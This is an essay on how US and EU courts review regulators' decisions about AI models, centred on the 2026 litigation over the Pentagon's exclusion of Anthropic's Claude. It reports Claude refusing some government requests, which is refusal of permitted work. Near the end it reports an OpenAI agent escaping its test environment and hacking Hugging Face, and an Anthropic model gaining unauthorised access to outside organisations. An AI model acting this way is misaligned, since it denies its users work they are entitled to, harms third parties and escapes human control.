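Judges have good reason to defer when nobody could have produced better evidence in time. This applies to forecasts of how often criminals will misuse a new model, and to decisions about how far a survey of some users applies to everyone else, a judgment the justices left to NHTSA even as they ruled against it. It also applies to the effects of a model recognising that it is being tested, if the regulator admits the problem and explains how it has allowed for them. Under *Ethyl*, the severity of the harm would also matter. A regulator could act on a fairly small chance that a model would help someone spread a disease, but it would need firmer evidence to withdraw a chatbot that occasionally gives bad tax advice.

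One objection to deferring on uncertain science is that it gives regulators the most freedom when they know the least. An agency could claim to be at the frontiers of science and ban nearly anything. The court in *Ethyl* answered this partly by pointing out that the EPA had chosen a gradual measure to match uncertain evidence. A regulator with a worrying but incomplete set of tests could restrict a model for 60 days and publish the tests that would settle the question. A judge could defer to that restriction much more comfortably than to a permanent withdrawal based on the same evidence. Under *Glover*, the agency would still choose between 60 days and 90.

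Scrutiny makes more sense for faults that the regulator could have corrected or disclosed. If it tested a version of the model that the company had since replaced, it should explain why the results still apply. If it did not keep its testers' instructions, the company cannot repeat the test, and the judge cannot tell whether the model or the tester caused the problem. A judge can check for these faults without knowing how an AI model works. The same is true when a regulator holds back a crucial analysis until the company can no longer answer it, which was the EPA's mistake over gaskets.

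The regulator should also have to consider what users will do instead. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, the company said that other publicly available models could do the same things. If that was true, the restriction would have pushed some users towards other models with the same flaw, and perhaps with weaker safeguards. The EPA made a similar mistake when it did not study replacement brakes and pipes. A regulator could often test this in a few days by giving the same tasks to several competing models. If the models performed equally well, it might still restrict the first one, for instance because it planned to deal with the others next, but it would have to give that reason.

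Bazelon's worry about technically illiterate judges is stronger when the two sides' experts disagree about the tests. A judge can see that an agency has ignored a filter, but may be unable to tell whether an attack that took seven hours shows a serious weakness or good design. In such a dispute, a court can usually only check that the regulator recorded the disagreement and explained why it preferred one view.

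Legislators could settle much of this by how they word the statute. If Congress let an agency restrict AI models that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" the public, *Ethyl* would be the natural precedent, and incomplete evidence could be enough. If Congress instead required the "least burdensome" measure, a company could argue from *Corrosion Proof Fittings* that the agency must test every filter, age limit and usage cap before withdrawing a model, and could release a new version before the agency had finished.

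## What reasons must an agency give? The two Claude exclusion rulings

In US administrative law, courts judge an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave when it made it. The Supreme Court therefore refused to consider the new reasons that NHTSA's lawyers offered for scrapping automatic seatbelts. Judges also cancel decisions that rest on a false reason, but they forgive harmless mistakes. In 2026 two courts used these rules to review the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic's Claude models, and reached opposite results within a month.

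### The general rules

In the late 1930s, while the SEC was considering plans to reorganise a utility holding company, the company's managers, including its president, C. T. Chenery, bought preferred shares in it. The SEC refused to let them exchange those shares for a stake in the new company, as other shareholders could, saying that earlier court rulings on managers' duties forbade the exchange. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Supreme Court found that the rulings did not forbid it. The SEC's lawyers argued that the agency's long experience of reorganisations justified the same result. The justices accepted that it might, but they sent the case back because the SEC had not given that reason when it made its decision. The SEC reached the same result again, this time citing its experience, and the Supreme Court upheld its decision in 1947.

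Under *Chenery*, an agency can therefore still reach the result it wants, but its officials have to supply the reasons, and its lawyers can't add to them later. Suppose the regulator withdrew the health chatbot because of the six dangerous answers, and discovered only after the maker sued that users could easily get round the proposed block. The regulator could not use that discovery to defend the original withdrawal, but it could issue a new withdrawal that relied on it.

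The reasons also have to be genuine. In 2018 the Commerce Secretary, Wilbur Ross, announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens, saying the Justice Department needed the data to protect minority voters. Documents showed that Ross had wanted the question since soon after taking office, and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court accepted that Ross could lawfully have added the question and that the evidence could support it. Five justices still sent the decision back because the stated reason seemed "contrived". The government then dropped the question because the census forms had to be printed.

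Officials may still start with a preference and have unstated political motives. In *Biden v. Texas* (2022), the Supreme Court allowed the government to end a policy of making asylum seekers wait in Mexico, although officials had favoured ending it from the start. They had spent six weeks reconsidering before they decided.

The harmless-error rule favours the agency, because the APA tells judges to take account of whether a mistake was prejudicial, and the challenger normally has to show that it was. If a regulator sends its notice to the chatbot's maker a day late and the maker replies in full anyway, the withdrawal stands. The rule is harder to apply when the regulator never asked for the maker's views, because nobody knows what it would have done after hearing them. Federal appeals courts have often been strict here. The D.C. Circuit held in 2003 that an agency that completely ignores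 a required procedure can't call the error harmless if there is any uncertainty about its effect.

### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and the two sides agreed on most of it. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed some things that its public terms did not, such as offensive cyber operations, but still ruled out the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine picks and attacks targets by itself. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it could enforce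 those limits only through the contract.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for such weapons, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with information about Americans. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

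Another dispute began after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. The Pentagon complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an article on the AI news site Bot Mutiny, says media reported that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a military software supplier, about the role of its technology in the capture. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the contractor's use of Claude.

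On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The first threat implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security, and the second that it was essential to national security. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

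### A decision on Friday and reasons on Monday

In a social media post on the afternoon of Friday 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also barred every company doing business with the US military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, and wrote, "This decision is final." Several agencies stopped using Claude the same day.

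The Pentagon put its reasons in writing afterwards, in a four-page memo dated 2 March by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei. Michael argued that a hostile company could disable Claude, or change its behaviour, in the middle of an operation. He thought the risk had grown as Anthropic insisted on its terms, sought a say over operations, attacked the Pentagon in the press and questioned the use of Claude abroad.

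Hegseth signed the formal determination under two separate statutes on 3 March, and Anthropic received the notices the next day. Each notice stated that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available", a sentence Anthropic (2026) quoted in its petition to the D.C. Circuit. On the morning the notices arrived, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" on the latest draft contract. Within days, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

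Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because Congress requires challenges under one of the statutes to go straight to the D.C. Circuit. In San Francisco, Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that suspended the President's order, Hegseth's post and the designation under the first statute. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency suspension of her order.

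In Washington, three judges refused on 8 April to stay the exclusion under the second statute. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's database entry, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. They agreed to hear the case quickly. In the meantime, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its contracts, while other agencies could use it.

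### The two statutes

Both statutes let officials exclude an information technology supplier without the usual procedures for banning a government contractor. Congress passed the first in 2010, out of concern that equipment from global suppliers could expose military networks to attack. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the whole government.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
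|---|---|---|
| Who can create the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Milder measures | Must not be reasonably available | Must not be reasonably available |
| Notice to the supplier beforehand | Not in the statute, though the Constitution may require it | Required, unless an urgent security interest justifies a delay |
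| Which court reviews it | A district court, under the APA | Only the D.C. Circuit |

Lin gave her final ruling on the § 3252 designation on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit ruled on the § 4713 exclusion on 25 September, by two votes to one.

### Was Claude a supply chain risk?

Lin held that § 3252 covers covert attacks by hostile parties, and that Anthropic had stated its limits openly. She wrote that a supplier does not become an adversary by asking probing questions or stubbornly insisting on contract terms. She also found that Michael's memo rested on a mistaken concern that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. Once the Pentagon has installed a version of Claude on its systems, Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down that version.

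The government's lawyers stopped defending that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version of Claude. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each version and decides when to install it, and that the government had offered no evidence that the tests would miss tampering. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other company's opaque AI model. The only remaining reason was the Pentagon's statement that it no longer trusted Anthropic, which Lin thought was not enough.

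In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view. Under § 4713, a risk exists if a person may manipulate a product to deny its function. According to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), written for CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully control and "deny" to mean decline to allow. On that reading, a supplier's motives do not matter. The majority wrote that it had no reason to doubt Anthropic's noble intentions.

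Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and the judges noted that Claude had refused government users more than once. The dispute over the operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Anthropic replied that it could not switch Claude off remotely. The majority thought this did not answer the concern, because Anthropic's choices enter each new version through training, and the Pentagon could not keep using old models "trapped in amber".

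Lin had also considered refusals by Claude. In 2025 it turned down some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version instead of the one for national security work. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice. But this doesn't really answer the D.C. Circuit, because an honest supplier's model can still refuse an order at a bad moment, and a military customer has good reason to care about that.

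The majority's reading is too broad. Every large AI company trains its models to refuse some requests, so the Pentagon could label any of them a supply chain risk whenever it disliked a refusal. Judge Karen Henderson made a similar objection in her dissent. She read "manipulate" alongside the words before it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it covers only subversive acts carried out by deception. She didn't think Congress meant the word to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront" enforcement of limits the government disliked. She warned that the company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. At the hearing in May, she had already said she saw no evidence of maliciousness, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

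Both readings of § 4713 have some support in the text. The majority's reading is supported by the phrase "extract data" in the same list, since a company can extract data without malice. But Henderson's is supported by the word "sabotage", which would add nothing if "manipulate" simply meant control, since every saboteur manipulates something.

### Did the Pentagon consider milder measures?

The two statutes use the same words about milder measures, and Lin found that Hegseth had only repeated those words. No document in the administrative record discussed a milder measure. Section 3252 also requires the Secretary to tell committees of Congress which milder measures he considered and why they would not do, but Hegseth's six identical letters left that out. Michael later stated in a declaration that the Pentagon had considered the question, though he named no option. Lin inferred that Hegseth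 had never made a reasoned decision about milder measures, and she cited an earlier ruling that an agency breaks the law when it gives a standard "mere lip service".

Lin thought the Pentagon had an obvious milder option. It could have used its normal buying powers to remove Claude, and Anthropic had offered to help. The government's lawyers objected that this option would not address Claude's use inside other contractors' products. Michael's memo had not mentioned that problem, so Lin gave the argument little weight, much as *Chenery* would suggest. She added that existing rules restrict subcontracts with suppliers the government has excluded.

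The D.C. Circuit majority accepted Hegseth's reasons for not using a milder measure. At the hearing, the judges had asked whether there were less intrusive ways to end the relationship, according to Notice & Comment. According to the opinion, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, Hegseth chose a "clean break" over the delay, expense and uncertainty of examining every possible use of Claude by each main contractor. Under the statute, milder measures count only if they are *reasonably* available, and a slow, costly inquiry may not be.

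This reason is plausible, because a large contractor may not know everywhere its software relies on Claude. But a total exclusion is almost always faster and more certain than sorting acceptable uses from unacceptable ones, so the same reason would justify nearly any exclusion. The Pentagon could have kept Claude out of weapons and surveillance systems, where Anthropic's two restrictions mattered, and left it in software that schedules repairs. The Fifth Circuit struck down most of the EPA's asbestos ban because the agency had not worked through options like this. The statute in that case was stricter, but the EPA had spent ten years on its decision, while the Pentagon had spent two working days on its written reasons.

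Whether a court may rely on a reason also depends on who gave it and when. On Lin's account, the March documents did not compare a clean break with any alternative. But the D.C. Circuit was also reviewing Hegseth's 3 June refusal of Anthropic's request to reconsider, and under the second *Chenery* ruling an agency may give new reasons when it decides again. The court could therefore properly rely on an explanation of the clean break that the Pentagon gave in June, but relying on one that came from the judges or the government's lawyers would be hard to reconcile with *Chenery*.

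### Did the lack of notice matter?

Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only after it sued. Lin held that this violated the Fifth Amendment, which entitles a US company to notice and a chance to reply before the government takes such a step, unless there is real urgency. She found no urgency because the fear that Anthropic could interfere during an operation was unfounded and the Pentagon itself decided when to install new versions. The Pentagon had also broken its own regulation, which requires a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, whose job was research and engineering, wrote the assessment instead, while he was negotiating the contract. He explained that his office had taken over such work for AI, but no one had changed the regulation.

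The government argued that none of this affected the outcome, and pointed to Hegseth's firm commitment to his decision. Lin disagreed, because Hegseth might have changed his mind with better information. Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake about switching Claude off. Lin relied partly on *Hesai*, which the D.C. Circuit had decided nine days earlier. That case concerned a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company". The court had refused to presume that a chance to respond beforehand would have made no difference.

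In Anthropic's case, the D.C. Circuit could rely on more than a presumption. The Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting documents on 19 March, Anthropic replied, and Hegseth rejected its challenge on 3 June. The majority concluded that Anthropic could no longer show harm from the lack of an earlier hearing, because it had "already mounted a failed challenge". The majority did not need to decide whether Hegseth had been right to claim urgency under § 4713. It also rejected the constitutional claim, reasoning that the need for speed justified holding the hearing after the exclusion.

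This argument has some merit, because a judge who orders a hearing that has in effect already taken place may only cause delay. But the June refusal is good evidence of what Hegseth would have done in February only if he considered the reply with an open mind, and by then he had told the public that his decision was final. Officials find it much easier to drop a proposal than to reverse an announced decision. If courts regularly accept a later hearing as a cure, an agency loses little by skipping the earlier one.

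### Was the stated reason the real one?

Lin decided that the security reasons were probably a pretext. Only one document supporting the designation predated Hegseth's post, and it contained no evidence of the claimed risks. The Pentagon had never recorded a supply chain concern in its years of work with Anthropic. Its explanation also changed. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but by 24 March he described only the danger from new versions.

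The government's own conduct also counted against it. Michael's email about being "very close" to a deal came two days after he called the company an unacceptable threat. Later the government discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and news reports said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had started using it. The government's lawyers cited *Biden v. Texas* to argue that Hegseth was allowed to have a preference from the outset. Lin replied that officials in that case had taken six weeks to reconsider, while the Pentagon produced its factual basis in one working day.

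She concluded that the real motive was to punish Anthropic for publicly criticising the government, which also violated the First Amendment. She based this partly on Michael's memo, which listed the company's "increasingly hostile" behaviour in the press among the causes of the risk.

The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but held that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion. In the majority's view, the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential. The timing fits that account, since Anthropic had argued for AI regulation for years without losing its contracts, and Hegseth acted when his deadline on the contract passed.

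Lin answered this by pointing to a court filing in which the government said it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude regardless of what the contract allowed. If so, she reasoned, signing the contract would not have prevented the designation, so the refusal to sign could not explain it. The government would probably say that the refusal had destroyed its trust. Neither account explains everything. The government did not need to ban contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic to get a better contract, and a wish to silence a critic doesn't explain why negotiations continued into March.

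### Wording, record or deference?

The two courts reviewed somewhat different measures. Lin reviewed the President's order to all agencies, Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic and the § 3252 designation. The government admitted that no statute authorised the contractor ban, but Hegseth had never withdrawn it. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain under § 4713, which is much easier to defend as a way of protecting military systems.

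The wording of the statutes explains most of the disagreement over whether Claude was a risk. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower § 3252, which uses "an adversary" and "subvert" where § 4713 uses "any person" and "manipulate". The difference in verbs is less noticeable, but it mattered at least as much to the outcome. Henderson accepted that § 4713 governed but thought it did not cover Anthropic. If one more judge had agreed with her, Anthropic would have won under both statutes.

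The two courts had more similar evidence than their different results suggest. Michael's memo was the main source of reasons in both cases. Lin also had sworn statements from Anthropic about how Claude works on military systems, which the government did not rebut, and she could use documents from outside the record to assess pretext. The D.C. Circuit had the June decision and the exchange that led to it. These differences help explain why the courts disagreed about whether the lack of notice had done harm.

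Deference probably explains most of the disagreement about milder measures, because the words were identical and the March notices contained the same bare sentence. The majority in Washington said it owed the Pentagon more deference on national security. Lin said she would have reached her conclusion about the risk even with "maximum deference", since the record contained nothing to defer to. Her approach to milder measures seems better, because a court needs some sign that an official judged a milder measure would fail before it can respect that judgment.

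Commentators have mostly objected to the ruling that went against their side. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. Thayer, who filed a brief for the government in Washington, agrees with Lin that the government cannot end judicial review by invoking "national security". CCIA complains that the D.C. Circuit has turned a defence against foreign spying into a way to pressure ordinary suppliers.

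### The appeals

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or the full court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, that he skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with earlier rulings, including Lin's. The full court rarely rehears a case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to do so this time, because in three major cases since 2018 it has overturned three-judge panels that ruled for the executive. The request was still undecided when that article appeared on 20 November. If the full court takes the case, it will normally set aside the September judgment while it reconsiders.

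The government appealed the California court's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and both sides asked to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. A challenge to Lin's August judgment would go to the same court. Lin had cancelled the § 3252 designation and refused the government's request to send it back to the agency while leaving it in force. The D.C. Circuit had allowed that remedy in *Hesai*, where it found only procedural errors, but Lin had also found that the designation broke the statute. She also refused to delay her order by seven days.

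For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its supply chain under § 4713, and Lin's order protects Anthropic from the § 3252 designation, the contractor ban and the President's instruction to other agencies. Bot Mutiny cites a WIRED report that appeals in both cases could take years.

### A buyer, not a safety regulator

The Pentagon was acting as a customer that wanted a product for military use. It did not find that Claude harmed the public or try to take Claude off the market. It complained that Claude had too many safety restrictions, whereas a safety regulator would usually complain of too few. This makes the two rulings awkward precedents for reviewing measures against dangerous AI systems.

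The D.C. Circuit's ruling is the harder of the two to apply to technical regulators. The Supreme Court said in 1940 that the government, like a private business, may generally choose whom it deals with, and judges are reluctant to tell an army what to buy in wartime. An FDA order that stopped every hospital from using a diagnostic tool would interfere with dealings between other people. The FDA would have to justify the order under its own statute. It could not rely on a customer's freedom to choose its suppliers, and it usually could not claim the extra deference that judges give to national security assessments.

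Lin's ruling transfers better to other agencies, partly because she refused to treat the Pentagon as an ordinary buyer. Courts give the government more latitude to restrict speech when it manages its own contractors. She held that this latitude did not apply because Hegseth had tried to control whom private companies could deal with outside their military work. Her findings on reasons, pretext and harmless error also come from general administrative law, so they would apply to any agency whose decisions courts review under the APA. They would not apply to the Commerce Department when it restricts a model under its export powers, as it did in June.

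Even so, her finding on milder measures depended on § 3252, which expressly required Hegseth to rule them out and to tell Congress why. Few US safety statutes contain such a duty. Without one, the health chatbot's maker would have to rely on *State Farm* and show that the regulator had ignored an obvious alternative. The maker would also be unlikely to find evidence of motive like Anthropic's, because regulators seldom announce a sanction on social media, call it final and write their risk assessment afterwards.

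## How do EU courts review the same choices?

If the health chatbot's maker sold it in the EU, it could argue that a milder measure was available without a clause like the one in § 3252, because EU regulators must respect proportionality whatever the statute provides. But when a decision depends on technical judgment, EU judges have usually asked only whether the measure was plainly wrong. They have examined the regulator's evidence more closely, and regulators have tended to lose on the evidence.

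### The powers in the AI Act

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy, shows the text now in force. These are the main measures:

| Measure | Who takes it | Condition or limit | Where a company can sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to correct, withdraw or recall an AI system (Article 79) | National authority | The system breaks the Act | National court |
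| Order to remove a remaining danger (Article 82) | National authority | A high-risk system obeys the Act but still presents a risk | National court |
| Request to reduce a model's risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall it (Article 93) | Commission | "Necessary and appropriate" | General Court |
| Fine over an AI system (Article 99) | National authority | Up to €35 million or 7% of turnover for a banned practice, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches | National court |
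| Fine on the provider of a general-purpose model (Article 101) | Commission | Intentional or negligent breach | General Court |

The General Court hears companies' cases against the Commission, and the Court of Justice hears appeals on points of law.

Under Article 79, the national authority first tells the company to fix, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. If the company does too little, the authority must restrict or ban the system in its own country, and tell the Commission and the other member states what it did and what the company argued. The measure counts as justified if nobody objects within three months, or 30 days for a banned practice. If somebody objects, the Commission decides whether the measure was justified, and every member state has to follow its decision. A company could therefore end up challenging the same ban in both a national court and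 the General Court.

National authorities cannot use much of this yet. The July amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as Help Net Security reported. Until then the authorities will mainly enforce the bans on certain practices and the transparency rules, such as the duty to tell people they are talking to a machine.

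The amendments, published in the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, also moved oversight of many well-known products from national authorities to the AI Office. The AI Office now has sole charge of most AI systems whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model, which would normally include ChatGPT. National authorities still oversee AI in products with their own safety laws, so they would still handle a health chatbot that counts as a medical device.

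Read literally, Article 93 lets the Commission recall a model more easily than it can demand a better filter. Before the Commission can ask a provider to reduce a model's risks, the AI Office must have evaluated the model and found serious, well-supported grounds for concern about a danger to the EU as a whole. The Act attaches no such condition to a request to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The recital that explains the power, reproduced in the online edition Springlex (2024), lists the measures without ranking them. A court would probably reject the literal reading, because a recall is hardly "necessary" if a filter would be enough.

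Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, the Commission can also act before it opens formal proceedings. In urgent cases, it may order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, if the provider appears to have broken the Act and there is a risk of serious damage.

### What the company can see and say beforehand

Model providers and operators of AI systems both have the rights set out in the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation. The regulator must state the exact grounds for its measure, tell the company how to challenge it, and normally give the company at least ten working days to comment first. In an emergency, the regulator may act before hearing the company, but must then hear it as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. The D.C. Circuit reached a similar result for Anthropic when it treated the company's failed challenge in June as a substitute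 for earlier notice. But an EU regulator that had already called its decision final, as Hegseth did, would have trouble showing that it had really reviewed the decision.

Before the Commission fines a model provider, the provider gets at least 21 days to submit a reply of no more than 50 pages. Only its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see the unredacted file, and they may not share the documents with its staff. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that the Commission has drafted similar limits for companies whose AI systems the AI Office supervises. Restricting access protects other companies' secrets, but it also keeps evidence from the engineers most likely to notice a badly designed test.

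The rules on testing could make it harder for a provider to contest the evidence against it. The Commission can require a provider to switch off any logging that would record its tests of a model, and the provider has no right to see the internal documents of the Commission or its scientific panel. If the AI Office treated its testers' instructions as internal, the chatbot's maker could not repeat the 200 conversations that produced six dangerous answers. The Commission is still allowed to disclose whatever it needs to prove a breach, and judges would probably insist that it do so, since they are reluctant to rely on evidence that the other side had no chance to answer.

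The amended rules for AI systems under the AI Office are more helpful on the choice of measure. The AI Office must explain in its preliminary findings which measures it is considering. If the company offers commitments that the AI Office thinks inadequate, it must reject them in a reasoned decision. The argument about a milder measure therefore starts before the decision and leaves a written record. Anthropic's lawyers could not find such a record in the Pentagon's file.

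### What the Commission has done since August

By early December 2026, the Commission did not appear to have opened formal proceedings against any model provider under the Act. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission had asked questions, most notably about two incidents from the summer. In one, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The two companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

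*AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely reason is that the Act does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market, so a company could argue that an accident during testing is not covered. EU judges would treat this as a question of law and decide it without deferring to the Commission.

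The companies would find it hard to challenge the questions themselves. The AI Office headed its first requests "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. Under the new rules for AI systems, a company need not answer a simple request but must answer one made by formal decision, which has to mention the right to go to court. The rules for models are less clear, because the Commission can fine a provider for failing to comply with a request.

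### How judges check the evidence

If the Commission made a company withdraw a model and the company asked the General Court to annul the decision, the judges would review technical questions for a manifest error of assessment. The General Court held in a 1996 case about state subsidies that the challenger must produce enough evidence to make the authority's assessment implausible. To meet that standard, the company would need more than an expert who reads the same test results differently.

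The courts partly make up for this by checking closely how the authority reached its view. In *Technische Universität München* (1991), a university had bought a Japanese electron microscope and wanted to import it free of duty, which it could do only if no equivalent European instrument existed. The Commission, advised by a group of experts, decided that Philips made one. But nothing showed that the experts knew enough about the university's field, and the university had had no chance to put its case to them. The Court of Justice declared the decision invalid and held that an authority with technical discretion must examine all the relevant facts carefully and impartially, hear the person affected, and give adequate reasons.

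The AI Office would have a similar problem if it judged the chatbot's doses dangerous and nobody on its team had medical training. A judge would not need medical training to notice this.

Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires EU institutions to state reasons for their legal acts. The reasons must be clear enough for the company concerned to understand the decision and for judges to check it, but they need not answer every argument. The Commission's lawyers normally cannot supply missing reasons in court, much as in the United States under *Chenery*.

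### Hormones, and a gentle version of proportionality

The Court of Justice gave the classic statement of proportionality in *Fedesa* (1990). The Council, in which ministers from the member states make EU law, had banned five hormones that farmers used to fatten cattle. Producers argued that scientists considered the hormones safe, that a ban would create a black market in more dangerous substances, and that labels on meat would be enough.

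The Court set out a three-part test, under which a measure must be suitable, necessary and not excessive. Applied strictly, the necessity requirement would have required the judges to compare the ban with labelling. But they asked only whether the ban was "manifestly inappropriate", because the treaties gave the Council political responsibility for agriculture.

The Council easily passed that lighter test. It wasn't obvious that permitting some of the hormones would prevent a black market, and the Council could reasonably think that labels would not remove the trade barriers created by differing national rules. The aim was important enough to justify even large losses for some businesses. A year later, under a stricter statute, the Fifth Circuit required the EPA to make the kind of comparison for asbestos that the Court of Justice had not required for hormones.

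The Court's reason for deferring to the Council does not fit the AI Office well. Ministers answer to voters and were making law for a whole industry, while the AI Office would be acting against one company under a law it did not write. EU courts have still applied the same light test to the Commission's technical decisions. A company usually has a better chance if it shows that the Commission prepared its decision badly and so never properly considered the milder measure.

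### Antibiotics and the duty to answer one's own experts

Farmers also used to feed animals small doses of antibiotics to make them grow faster. In 1998 the Council banned four of these products, including virginiamycin, which only Pfizer made. The Council feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass their resistance to bacteria in humans. Doctors would then lose a related drug for treating infections that resisted other antibiotics. Nobody had proved that this was happening. The EU's scientific committee on animal feed had advised that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, the country that had raised the concern.

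The Court of First Instance (now the General Court) upheld the ban in *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002). It held that an authority may act before it has proved a danger, but not against a purely hypothetical one, and that it needs the most thorough scientific assessment the circumstances allow. The authority may disagree with its own scientific committee only if it explains why, with reasons at least as scientifically serious as the committee's. The Council had done so, relying on reports by national and international health bodies and on a new experiment with rats.

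The judges also accepted that farmers could raise animals without virginiamycin, even if this cost more. The Council had given them about six months to stop using it and had promised to review the ban by the end of 2000. The court's president had refused Pfizer's 1999 request to suspend the ban until the judgment because public health outweighed the company's losses.

*Pfizer*, like *Ethyl*, the American case about leaded petrol, lets a regulator act on incomplete evidence. It also requires a regulator that rejects its scientific advisers' opinion to give scientific reasons. This check would matter for AI because the AI Office has its own scientific panel. If the panel concluded that a filter would make a model safe and the Commission recalled the model anyway, the Commission would have to answer the panel on scientific grounds, and a preference for caution would not be enough. The judges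 were more lenient on the same day in a parallel case about another of the four antibiotics, where the Council had not asked the committee for an opinion at all. They accepted that as an exception because the Council had other good scientific evidence, including the committee's advice on similar products.

More recently, the General Court has required some comparison of costs and benefits. In *BASF Agro* (2018), it annulled most of the Commission's restrictions on fipronil, a pesticide the Commission thought harmful to bees. The Commission's own policy on precaution called for an assessment of the benefits and costs of acting compared with doing nothing, and the Commission could not produce one. On the same day, the court upheld restrictions on three other pesticides. The assessment can be brief and needs nothing like the product-by-product figures that the EPA lacked for asbestos. But a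 regulator that withdrew the chatbot without any written assessment of the effects would risk having its decision annulled.

### A merger that depended on predictions

A case about packaging produced the Court of Justice's fullest account of what judges must check. Tetra Laval, whose subsidiary Tetra Pak dominated the market for drinks cartons, bought Sidel, a French maker of machines for producing plastic bottles. The Commission prohibited the merger in 2001. It predicted that Tetra would use its hold over carton customers to push them into buying Sidel's machines, and that Sidel would dominate its market too. The Court of First Instance found the evidence for this too weak and annulled the decision. The Commission appealed, arguing that the judges had gone beyond looking for manifest errors.

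In *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), the Court of Justice accepted that the Commission has some discretion in economic matters but held that judges must still check its evidence. They must ask whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it includes everything needed to assess a complex situation, and whether it can support the Commission's conclusions. The quality of the evidence is especially important when a prediction depends on a long chain of events whose links are hard to see.

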